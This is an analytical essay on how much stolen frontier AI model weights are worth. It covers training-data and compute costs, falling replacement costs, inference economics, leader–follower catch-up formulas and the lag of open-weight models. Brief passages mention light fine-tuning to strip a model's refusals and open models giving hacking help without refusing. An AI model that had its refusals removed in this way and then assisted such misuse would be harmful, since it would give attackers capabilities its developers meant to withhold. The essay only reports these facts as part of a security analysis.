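Cursor had engineers, customers and a commercial agreement. A thief with the same file would have to find substitutes for all of them.

Training data is one obstacle. Developers could take most of their pretraining text from the internet, but they have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. Kourabi and Patel describe how researchers did this for SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks. They began with 450,000 code changes proposed to public projects and kept a task only if at least one automatic test failed before the change, every such test passed after it, and the change broke nothing that had worked before. These and other filters left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original number. DeepSeek used a similar number of coding tasks, 24,667, to train its V3.2 model.

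A thief could repeat this with public code, but other tasks cost more. Kourabi and Patel say that a replica of a website for a model to practise on often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 300 would cost $6 million. Developers also hire doctors, lawyers and finance specialists to write tasks, explain the correct solutions and sometimes grade the model's answers. Most companies that build training environments sell them under exclusive contracts, although a few publish theirs. Exclusive contracts might preserve a leader's advantage better than a secret that an employee can explain in a conversation.

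Computing power is easier to obtain, at least for a legitimate company. Cursor used the hosted training platform of Fireworks AI, which later suffered the October break-ins, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026). A thief could try to rent chips too, but would have to put the stolen weights on someone else's machines, where the owner might notice. Whoever holds the weights also needs software that can run thousands of practice attempts at once. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the infrastructure Cursor built to train Composer 2 with the same tools and surrounding software that the finished model would use.

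Even a developer with the original weights and the right methods can lack the time or compute to combine them. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI didn't apply its new post-training to GPT-4.5, its largest base model, because doing so would have taken too much time, or too much compute for experiments, while it was under pressure from competitors. Larger models are harder to work with because every practice attempt takes longer and costs more.

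OpenAI's spending gives some idea of the scale of these experiments. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* puts the company's research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for training GPT-4.5 range from around $200 million, in its worked example, to somewhat less than the $500 million it estimates for xAI's Grok 4. Producing GPT-4.5's weights therefore probably took at most a tenth of that year's spending on research compute. The rest paid for other models and for experiments, many of which presumably failed. A thief who takes the file gets the result of the successful run but still has to learn what to try next.

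A government or large company could meet most of these requirements. A small criminal group probably couldn't, but it could still afford light fine-tuning, which may be enough to remove a model's refusals or adapt it to a single task.

### Weights that can help build their successors

Aschenbrenner thought weights were worth little without the recipe, with one exception. He feared that China would steal the weights of a model that could automate AI research just before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems develop better AI systems that then do the same, faster each time. Even if China had been far behind, it could use the stolen model to do its own research and start its own intelligence explosion, and he thought any American lead would then disappear.

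Owning an ordinary model's weights doesn't give someone the knowledge to train its successor. The developer's staff come up with ideas, write the training code, choose experiments and interpret the results. If a model can do all of that, its weights contain most of what Aschenbrenner called the recipe, or the model can work it out again. Anyone who copies the file can then use the model to develop a successor, and how much research it can do depends on how many copies they can run.

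Models already contribute to their successors in more limited ways, mainly by producing training data. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes one way to do this, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind. The program played 25,000 games against itself, using a base model's guesses to guide a long search through possible moves. The search found better moves than the base model did alone, but needed far more compute. DeepMind then trained the model to predict what the search would choose, so it could play better without searching, and repeated the process with the improved model.

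A language model's long reasoning can take the place of the search. The developer lets a model think for a long time, keeps its best answers and trains the next model to produce similar answers more directly. The paper mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained o3 on many runs of o1. AI Futures Project suspects OpenAI often does something similar, and gives the example of asking a model the same question 1,000 times and taking the most common answer. The method works best where someone can check the result, as in Go, mathematics and much programming. A model's judgement about which research project to pursue is harder to improve, because finding out whether the judgement was good may take months.

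Models also help prepare the training tasks. For SWE-rebench, a model read each project's files and wrote the instructions for installing it. For SWE-smith, a related project, models created new tasks by adding bugs to working code. Kourabi and Patel say some companies also have models write the criteria for grading answers, though in January 2026 people still wrote most of them. In all these cases the model works within a process that people designed, so a thief would have to know the process or have a model that could design one.

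AI companies expect models to take on much more of the research. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, and that Anthropic projects that in 2027 systems like Claude will be able to autonomously make breakthroughs that would otherwise take years. Both companies stand to gain if people believe these claims.

OpenAI's own research on professional work supports a more cautious view of automation. In its GDPval test of tasks from 44 occupations, experts judged GPT-5.2's work to be at least as good as a human professional's about 71% of the time. But OpenAI also found that experts worked faster and at lower cost with the models' help, which Kourabi and Patel take as evidence that the models were assisting experts without replacing them. GDPval doesn't test AI research, so it is only indirect evidence about how soon a stolen model could run a laboratory.

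Whether a model helps researchers or replaces them matters a great deal to a thief. Suppose a model can do a share s of the research work in almost no time, and people must do the rest at their usual speed. The project then runs 1/(1 - s) times as fast. If the model does half the work, research goes twice as fast, and if it does 90%, ten times as fast. But this assumes that the holder has people who can do the remaining 10%. A thief without them can't finish the research, even though the model does nearly all the work. Partial automation therefore helps a strong laboratory much more than a weak one, and Aschenbrenner's fear of a distant rival suddenly catching up applies only when s is very close to 1.

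The rival would also need chips to run the model and test the model's ideas. Aschenbrenner writes that the stolen weights would be all China needed to automate AI research, but he expects that China might be able to build larger clusters than the United States. A smaller country or a criminal group with the same file but fewer chips would gain much less from it.

### How a slowdown affects different holders

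To compare a fixed copy with one that its holder keeps training, the earlier formula for time near the frontier needs a small change:

time near the frontier = tolerated gap / (frontier's yearly gain - copy's yearly gain)

Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year, 10 from post-training and 5 from pretraining. A capable holder of the copied weights can achieve 8 of the 10 post-training points and will accept being up to 5 points behind the frontier. Real gains don't divide this neatly, because a better base model can also make post-training more effective.

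| | Frontier's yearly gain | Improved copy's yearly gain | Time near the frontier: fixed copy | Time near the frontier: improved copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 15 points | 8 points | 4 months | about 9 months |
| Pretraining gains stop | 10 points | 8 points | 6 months | 30 months |
| Post-training gains halve for everyone | 10 points | 4 points | 6 months | 10 months |

Whether pretraining stalls or post-training slows down, the frontier's gains fall to 10 points a year, so the fixed copy lasts six months. The improved copy lasts three times as long when pretraining stalls as when post-training slows down, because its holder can use most of the methods that still work.

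The holder's skill also matters a lot. If pretraining stalled and the holder could achieve only 4 of the 10 post-training points, the copy would stay close to the frontier for 10 months instead of 30. A pretraining slowdown can therefore make both a good base model and the methods for improving it more valuable, provided that the same person has both. Aschenbrenner was right that the methods become more valuable, but his comparison with GPT-4's weights leaves out how valuable a good base model might be to someone who has the methods.

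Suppose a thief steals a model that can do all of the research itself, takes three months to get it running, then has as many chips as the original developer and goes through the same improvements at the same speed. The thief would stay three months behind. That gap would be 15 points if the frontier were gaining 60 points a year, but less than 4 if it were gaining 15, so slower progress would shrink the thief's disadvantage. If the original developer stopped for three months while the thief carried on, the two would be level.

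## Why a plateau in training could make weights worth less

Anyone who copies a model has to pay to run it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that this cost could come to matter far more than having the weights. Reports at the time suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing only modest gains, while OpenAI's o1 did better the longer it worked on a problem. Ord thought the effects of putting most extra compute into inference would depend on whether developers used it to serve customers or to train better models.

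### When the extra compute goes into answering questions

Suppose training compute stays near GPT-4's level while developers spend 100 times as much inference compute on each answer. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference compute helps about as much as five times as much pretraining, so a hundredfold increase helps about as much as 25 times as much pretraining. None of this improvement is in the weights, so a thief gets a GPT-4-level model and has to pay for the extra inference compute on every answer.

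On this view, the theft saves the thief only the replacement cost, which Ord took to fall about fourfold a year as algorithms and chips improve. If a model cost $100 million to train, then after t years

replacement cost = $100 million / 4^t

This comes to $25 million after one year, $6.25 million after two and about $1.6 million after three.

Meanwhile, running costs rise. If a rival expects to spend $100 million running the stolen model over its life, as much as it cost to train, stealing the weights halves the rival's total cost. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, running the model costs $10 billion and the theft saves only 1%. Two years later, when the rival could train an equivalent model for $6.25 million, the theft saves less than 0.1%.

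How much this matters depends on how heavily the thief uses the model. In Ord's rough comparison, pretraining compute is proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens it trains on, and inference compute is proportional to its size times the number of tokens it produces. The size cancels out, so inference has used more compute than pretraining once the model has produced more tokens than it trained on. Ord assumes 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, so this happens after 10 billion answers. At 100,000 tokens per answer, it happens after 100 million. Ord says commercial frontier systems usually pass this point.

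A thief who asked the model 1,000 questions would generate only 100 million tokens even at the higher rate, or 1/100,000 of the training total. Stealing the weights would still save the thief almost the entire cost of having the model.

The cost of training a replacement limits the weights' value only for someone who could train one. A government laboratory with chips and engineers has no reason to pay more for GPT-4's weights than it would cost to train an equally good model. A criminal group without engineers can't train one. To that group, the weights are worth whatever it can gain from using the model, minus the running costs, until it can get an equivalent some other way.

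### Why a copy can last longer and still be worth less

Ord's conclusion is compatible with the claim that slower progress keeps a model useful for longer. If training has reached a plateau, a stolen copy can stay nearly as good as the leaders' newest weights for years. A thief who spends as much on each answer as the leaders do should get similar results.

A thief with weights as good as the leaders' but only a tenth of their inference compute would have about a fifth of their effective compute. If the leaders then increased their inference compute another tenfold and the thief couldn't, the thief would have about a twenty-fifth. How long the stolen copy stays near the frontier would depend more on how many chips its holder has than on the copy's age.

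The copied model also has to be able to use the extra compute. Ord notes that many ways of using more compute for inference stop helping beyond some point, and that getting past it takes substantial research. OpenAI showed o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, without reaching such a limit. A GPT-4-level model might waste most of an increase that large. A model copied before its developer trained it to reason at length could therefore fall behind quickly, unless whoever held the copy could do that training.

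### How fast the replacement cost falls

Ord's fourfold figure is close to the 3.9-fold yearly gain used earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives yearly gains of about 1.3 times for hardware and 3 times for algorithms, which multiply to the same 3.9. But the threefold figure for algorithms comes from research on pretraining between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out gains from reasoning training.

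More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, found that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained each generation with a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer who wants the same capability a year later therefore needs only about a sixth of the compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

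The estimate of k is based on only 12 models and is sensitive to which ones are used. Using only Llama 2 gives a fourfold yearly fall, while using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. Extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. The full range is from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a simpler method. For a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, it lists the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and measures progress by how fast that compute fell. Across scores, the median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

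MIRI included distilled models because it was measuring how little compute followers need to catch up. Ho and colleagues excluded them because a distilled model's training compute doesn't include the compute used for its teacher. This choice can't explain the whole difference, since MIRI says that Ho and colleagues got similar results in an appendix that included distilled models. Using a method like MIRI's, Ho and colleagues got a median of about tenfold. MIRI also looked only at 2023 to 2025 and used an index that heavily weights newer skills, such as using software tools, which nobody had trained the older models to do.

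Under MIRI's method, one developer's inefficiency can look like progress by everyone else. xAI's Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute, was the first model to reach one of the scores. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less, without any major discovery in between. The estimated yearly fall in the compute needed for that score was about 30,000-fold, and it remained very steep when MIRI removed Grok 3. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the available estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50.

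The table below applies these rates to a $100 million training run. The estimates other than Ord's cover only training compute, so their costs also include a 1.3-fold hardware gain each year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 4-fold, including hardware | $25 million | $6.25 million | $1.6 million |
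| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | $13 million | $1.6 million | $210,000 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | $7.7 million | $590,000 | $46,000 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | $4.8 million | $230,000 | $11,000 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | $1.3 million | $16,000 | $210 |

It is unrealistic to expect to match a $100 million model for $210. The faster rates describe how cheaply developers matched benchmark scores over a short period, often by learning from existing models, and matching a score is easier than matching everything a model can do. Still, even if Epoch AI's best guess is right, a stolen file would lose its replacement value much faster than Ord assumed.

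Higher running costs also offset some of the savings in training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and the newer, smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it used many more tokens in its answers. A rival who trained a replacement like this would save on training but pay more for inference.

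A plateau might slow the fall in replacement cost. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the most important algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. In his team's experiments on a small version of GPT-2, combining three techniques that help at any scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. But he credits the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, with a 10- to 50-fold saving at large scale. If training runs stopped growing, developers might find fewer advances like the transformer. Ord assumes that the replacement cost would keep falling at its historical rate, even though the growth of training runs may have helped cause that fall.

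Better training data could keep the cost falling anyway. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than algorithms that work best at scale.

### When the extra compute goes into training

Ord's argument for a lower value depends on developers spending the extra inference compute on customers' questions. They could instead use it to produce better weights, which is how AlphaGo Zero, the Go program described earlier, learned. Ord calls the program's long search for moves "amplification" because it makes the model stronger but takes more compute to run. Training the model to match the results of the search is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model with more inference compute.

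AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and played 4.9 million games against itself in 40 days. Ord calculates that DeepMind went through the cycle about 1,960 times. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. Its final rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. The weights alone could therefore play at about the level of a human professional.

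DeepMind had paid for the search that produced this ability. Someone who copied the final weights would have a professional-level player that needed very little compute for each move. If the same approach works for language models, each round of amplification and distillation stores more of the results of the leader's inference spending in the weights, which makes them more valuable to steal. The weights may also go out of date sooner, because a round could take much less time than a new pretraining run.

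Some of the ability would remain outside the weights. AlphaGo Zero is rated 2,130 points lower without search than with it. Under the standard formula for Go and chess ratings, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it. A thief who had the weights would still need the search method and enough chips to get the rest of the ability.

Ord doesn't know whether the cycle would work well for language models. It might soon stop producing gains or require ever larger models. Less ambitiously, developers could use reasoning models to write and select better pretraining data, which would let them scale up pretraining again. He also points out that a company could go through many rounds of the cycle without releasing anything. In that case, a thief might get a model far better than any the public knew about.

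### What happened to prices

Developers seem to have used inference compute in both ways. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as one would expect if developers were spending more on each answer.

They also estimated how much of the progress was associated with higher spending. Their main sample included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores improved about half as fast when they held cost constant. On competition mathematics and programming, the same adjustment reduced the rate of improvement by less than a fifth, though the programming estimate used only 13 data points. They suggest that reinforcement learning may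 have improved mathematics and programming without directly making models more expensive to run. If so, much of the improvement in those fields is in the weights, as in Ord's training scenario.

During the same period, the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI uses similar figures to reply to Ord's argument, made in later essays, that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer and more expensive reasoning. Epoch AI agrees that new abilities can be expensive at first, but thinks the expense is temporary. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each token from the newer model cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold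 in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

Earlier that month, Ord had answered questions about his essays in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. He was concerned about rapidly rising costs, which might barely affect scores on a benchmark that ignores the cost of each answer. He expected only a little slowing in 2026 and noticeable slowing from 2027 onwards. He and Epoch AI could both be right, because the cost of a given ability can fall every year while the cost of the best available performance rises.

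Most of these price cuts wouldn't help a thief who keeps using the original weights, because much of the fall comes from smaller models that match larger ones and from models that reach an answer in fewer tokens. The thief benefits only from cheaper hardware and better software for running the weights. Suppose a copy costs $10 million a year to run and hardware costs fall by 30% a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use. After two years, running it costs $4.9 million a year. If the price of that level of performance has fallen fivefold a year, a newer model does the same work for $400,000.

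The copy is then as capable as ever but costs about twelve times as much to run as an equally capable newer model. Better software would reduce the cost difference, but a heavy user with access to the newer model would still have good reason to switch. Epoch AI's evidence therefore weakens Ord's claim that high inference costs will persist, but it supports his view that stolen weights lose value.

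A high running cost can still be worth paying if the work is valuable enough. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models do tasks at the edge of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. This percentage hasn't risen as models have improved, so Redwood attributes the growing cost of running them to longer tasks. A government could spend far more on running a stolen model than its developer spent on training it, and still spend less than it would on hiring people to do the same work.

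### Who could afford to run a stolen model

At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, running one copy at 50 tokens a second would cost about $7,900 a year. A hundred thousand copies would cost about $790 million a year, nearly eight times the cost of a $100 million training run. If each task needed 100 times as many tokens, the same copies would finish a hundredth as many tasks, and restoring the original output would take ten million copies, at about $79 billion a year.

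A small user would probably pay more per token than RAND's figure implies. Providers keep costs down by serving many customers on the same chips, but someone running one copy of a large model still needs enough chips to hold all of it.

Large users also need chips to run the model. Ord cites Dario Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it, but a thief who steals the weights doesn't get those chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A country with a thousandth of that memory could run 33,000 to 171,000. That might be enough for a large hacking or research programme, but not enough to compete with the biggest AI companies.

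A thief who rented chips would also have to compete with legitimate users for them. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a shortage is likely if current trends continue, and it would probably raise the price of frontier capabilities. AI companies' researchers are adding to the demand. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, coding agent use by OpenAI's researchers, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

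None of this is much of an obstacle to someone who needs only a few successes. MIRI cites a paper in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Even if the cost rose tenfold, a criminal group could buy 100 attacks for $24,000. MIRI concludes that many malicious users should care more about whether a model can do a task at all than about how many tokens it takes. A commenter who criticized MIRI's method agreed that such small sums wouldn't stop anyone if the tasks were catastrophically dangerous. But the commenter thought today's models were still far from being able to do such tasks, and that cost does matter for the hardest economically useful work they can do.

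## Why slower progress may let everyone else catch up

The cost of replacing a stolen model matters to someone who would have to train the substitute. Often another developer trains one and publishes the weights, and then the only cost is the chips to run it. If slower progress gives other developers time to catch up, a stolen model could stay close to the best in the world and still be no better than one that anyone can download.

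### Two effects of cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford to reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the leader's, buys a better model each year.

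They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

If i is the money spent on training compute, f_h turns that money into arithmetic operations, and f_a turns the operations into performance, p. Cheaper chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Either change reduces the i needed to reach a given p, which is the access effect, and increases the p achieved with a given i, which is the performance effect. As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

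Neither effect closes the gap between developers. Suppose the leader scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a follower scores 150, and both gain 15 points a year. The follower reaches 160 after eight months, but by then the leader has reached 170. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval before others can reproduce a new capability the "critical period". For someone who relies on those others for an alternative, a copy of the leader's model stays ahead of substitutes for the same length of time.

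This changes if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Suppose scores above 165 make no difference to some job, and the leader reaches 165 in four months and the follower in twelve. After twelve months their models are equally useful for that job, so a stolen copy of the leader's model would not help the follower do it better.

Pilz and colleagues describe technical ceilings, where a model has already extracted everything useful from its training data, and practical ones, where better performance no longer helps anybody. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves little room for improvement. A device that responds to a fixed set of voice commands doesn't benefit from recognising rarer words. Rapidly diminishing returns can have much the same effect, because the leader gains less and less from each improvement.

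The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, and developers can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. Leaders have widened the gap by raising their spending faster than others, keeping some methods secret, and in some cases designing their own chips. But published weights and industrial espionage let others use models without paying to train them.

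The access effect also depends on chips and algorithms continuing to get more efficient. If they stopped, followers with fixed budgets would stop improving too, whereas a ceiling holds back only the developers who have reached it.

### How a leader's advantage can peak and then shrink

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues take a case that is harder for followers, in which the leader spends more every year. The follower always spends the same amount. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms multiply the follower's effective compute by 1.4 × 2.8, or 3.92, each year. The leader gets the same improvements and also multiplies its spending by 3.57, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. (The 3.57 is the historical fivefold growth in training compute divided by the 1.4-fold gain from hardware.)

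If both begin with C0 operations, the pretraining formula gives the difference in their prediction error after t years as

gap = 1070 C0^(-0.155) × (3.92^(-0.155t) - 14^(-0.155t))

The floor of 1.7 cancels out because it is the same for both. The first term in the brackets is the share of the original removable error that the follower still has, and the second is the leader's share. The follower's removable error falls by about 19% a year and the leader's by about 34%.

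At first the leader pulls ahead. But 34% of a small error is a small improvement, and the leader's error soon becomes small. Once the leader has only about 52% as much removable error as the follower, the two errors are falling by the same amount each year, and the gap stops growing. After that the follower gains more each year than the leader does. Setting the rate of change of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

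t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57)

The numerator is about 0.658 and the denominator about 0.197, so the peak comes after 3.3 years.

The table applies the formula to the paper's example of a follower who spends $1,000 on each training run, which initially buys about 10^20 operations.

| Years | Leader's spending per run | Follower's removable error | Leader's removable error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
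| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

By the tenth year, the leader spends 340,000 times as much as the follower, but its advantage is less than half its peak.

The follower's starting budget affects the size of the gap but not how long it takes to peak, counted from the date when that budget could train the best model in the world. For a developer who kept spending what it took to train GPT-4 in March 2023 (about 2 × 10^25 operations), the gap would peak in mid-2026 at only 0.030. The timing is sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years, though their formula gives about nine.

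Under the formula, slower growth in the leader's spending helps the follower catch up, but slower algorithmic progress leaves it further behind. In the $1,000 example, if the leader's spending only doubles each year, the gap peaks at 0.13 instead of 0.20. If spending grows as before but better algorithms multiply everyone's effective compute by 1.4 a year instead of 2.8, the gap peaks at 0.32, after 5.4 years. The slowdown at the frontier is similar in both cases, with the leader's effective compute growing seven- or eightfold a year instead of 14-fold. The results differ because slower spending affects only the leader, while slower algorithmic progress also takes away improvements that the follower was relying on.

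A copy of the leader's model stolen at the peak would also keep its lead for some time, since the fixed-budget follower would need another 3.1 years to match it. At GPT-4's budget, the stolen model would be better by at most 0.030 during that time. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the advantage of a stolen model but don't necessarily make it end sooner.

### What the paper's own data support

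Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only want to run models to catch up much faster. They consider a user who can pay one cent per million tokens. Based on the slowest of several estimated price trends, they assume this budget can run a model nine times as large each year. A model ten times as large corresponds to about a hundred times as much training compute, so the user catches up quickly and can eventually afford the best model. This assumes that someone is willing to sell or publish that model.

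Their data support this part of the argument best. They compared the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, using MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice academic questions, and found rapid convergence. For the training comparison, they had no good figures on compute, so they used the number of weights in each model as a rough substitute. They say the performance gap looked constant or even growing, but they call this evidence inconclusive. In the price comparison, the gap was widest in 2023 and 2024, which doesn't fit their training formula, because the formula puts the peak around 2027 for models with about 7 billion weights.

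Models' scores on a benchmark can also converge because no model can score above 100%. Performance might never converge on tasks in which models compete directly, because a developer with fast-growing compute can keep finding situations its opponent hasn't learned to handle. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the same research, goes further and suggests that the biggest advantages of very large training budgets may already have arrived. That conclusion seems premature because the training data show no clear direction.

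### What equal models do to the value of a theft

Most of the evidence, then, concerns access to models that other people have trained. Banerjee is also considering such access when he questions what frontier weights add to a good open-weight model. He also doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model. The original developer has more chips and lower costs per user, and if the thief had taken an unreleased model, the developer could start selling its best model for less than the thief charges. So although he thinks some governments might pay $100 million or more for frontier weights, he isn't sure the weights would be worth much to them.

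Banerjee also lists misuse as a motive, since a thief can retrain a stolen model to remove its refusals. But anyone can do the same to an open-weight model, and some of those refuse little to begin with. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, it helped them with hacking tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder. The main advantage of stolen weights over free ones for a criminal is therefore greater capability.

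Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, argues for continuing to protect AI developers even if China catches up. Once models do much of the work of AI research, two countries with equally advanced AI have a strong incentive to sabotage each other's models and training data, and a developer that lost a few weeks at the wrong moment might never recover. She adds that other countries with skilled hackers may still be behind and have plenty to gain from stealing a model. The risk of sabotage would justify protection even if a copy of the weights were worth nothing to an intruder.

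### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated that from January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models took an average of 3.5 months to match earlier frontier models (90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months). At any one time, they trailed the frontier by an average of 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

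The increase is too small to establish a trend. The newer figure lies within the older interval, and the two calculations differ. In both, an open-weight model counts as having caught up when its score isn't significantly lower than the frontier model's, which shortens the measured lag. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the 2026 lag rose from four months to six. Six months fits the 8-point difference better, since 8 points is a little over six months of progress at 15 points a year.

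Even six months may underestimate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise more for the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

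Hacking ability is relevant to the theft of model weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

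| Measure | Period or models | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| ECI, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

Kimi K3 shows how much the size of the American lead depends on what is measured. In May 2026, Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes the model as rivalling the leading American models on key benchmarks, and as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink.

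*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint government evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, however, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. One test used 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but couldn't complete the hardest stages. A thief interested in cyberattacks could therefore still have gained something from stealing an American model that summer, even though the general benchmarks suggested otherwise.

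### Two models that leaked

Two leaks of model weights offer a more direct test, because free alternatives followed both. In late February 2023, Meta began giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. In July, Meta released Llama 2, free for most commercial uses, and reported that it did better than the original on most benchmarks. The leaked weights had kept their lead over free models for about four and a half months.

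In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model built on Llama 2. On 17 April, less than three months after miqu appeared, Mistral published the weights of a stronger model, Mixtral 8x22B. Meta released Llama 3 the next day and reported that human judges preferred its 70-billion-weight version to Mistral Medium, the commercial model that users had compared with miqu.

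These cases are weak evidence of how long a stolen frontier model would stay valuable. Neither LLaMA nor miqu was as good as GPT-4, so rivals could match them more easily. Both companies whose models leaked also soon published better ones, which a developer that sells access to its models has little reason to do.

GPT-4 is a better guide, although nobody is known to have stolen it. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 caught up with it after about 14 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning problems, also finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match it. A thief who took GPT-4 on its release day would have had at least three times as long before open-weight models caught up as the people who downloaded LLaMA had.

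### What happened when the frontier did slow down

The same period is also the closest thing on record to a test of whether slower progress lets others catch up. By Epoch AI's scores, the best model rose from 126 points in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 130 in June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Falcon-40B, one of the leading open-weight models of May 2023, scores 104 in Epoch AI's later table, and DeepSeek-V2, released a year later, scores about 125. Open-weight models therefore gained roughly 20 points a year while the frontier gained about 3.

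In July 2024 the gap closed. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

A copy of GPT-4 would have fit the catch-up argument. After 14 months, it would still have been within 4 points of the frontier, but free models had caught up with it. Catching up took that long because open-weight developers started more than 20 points behind.

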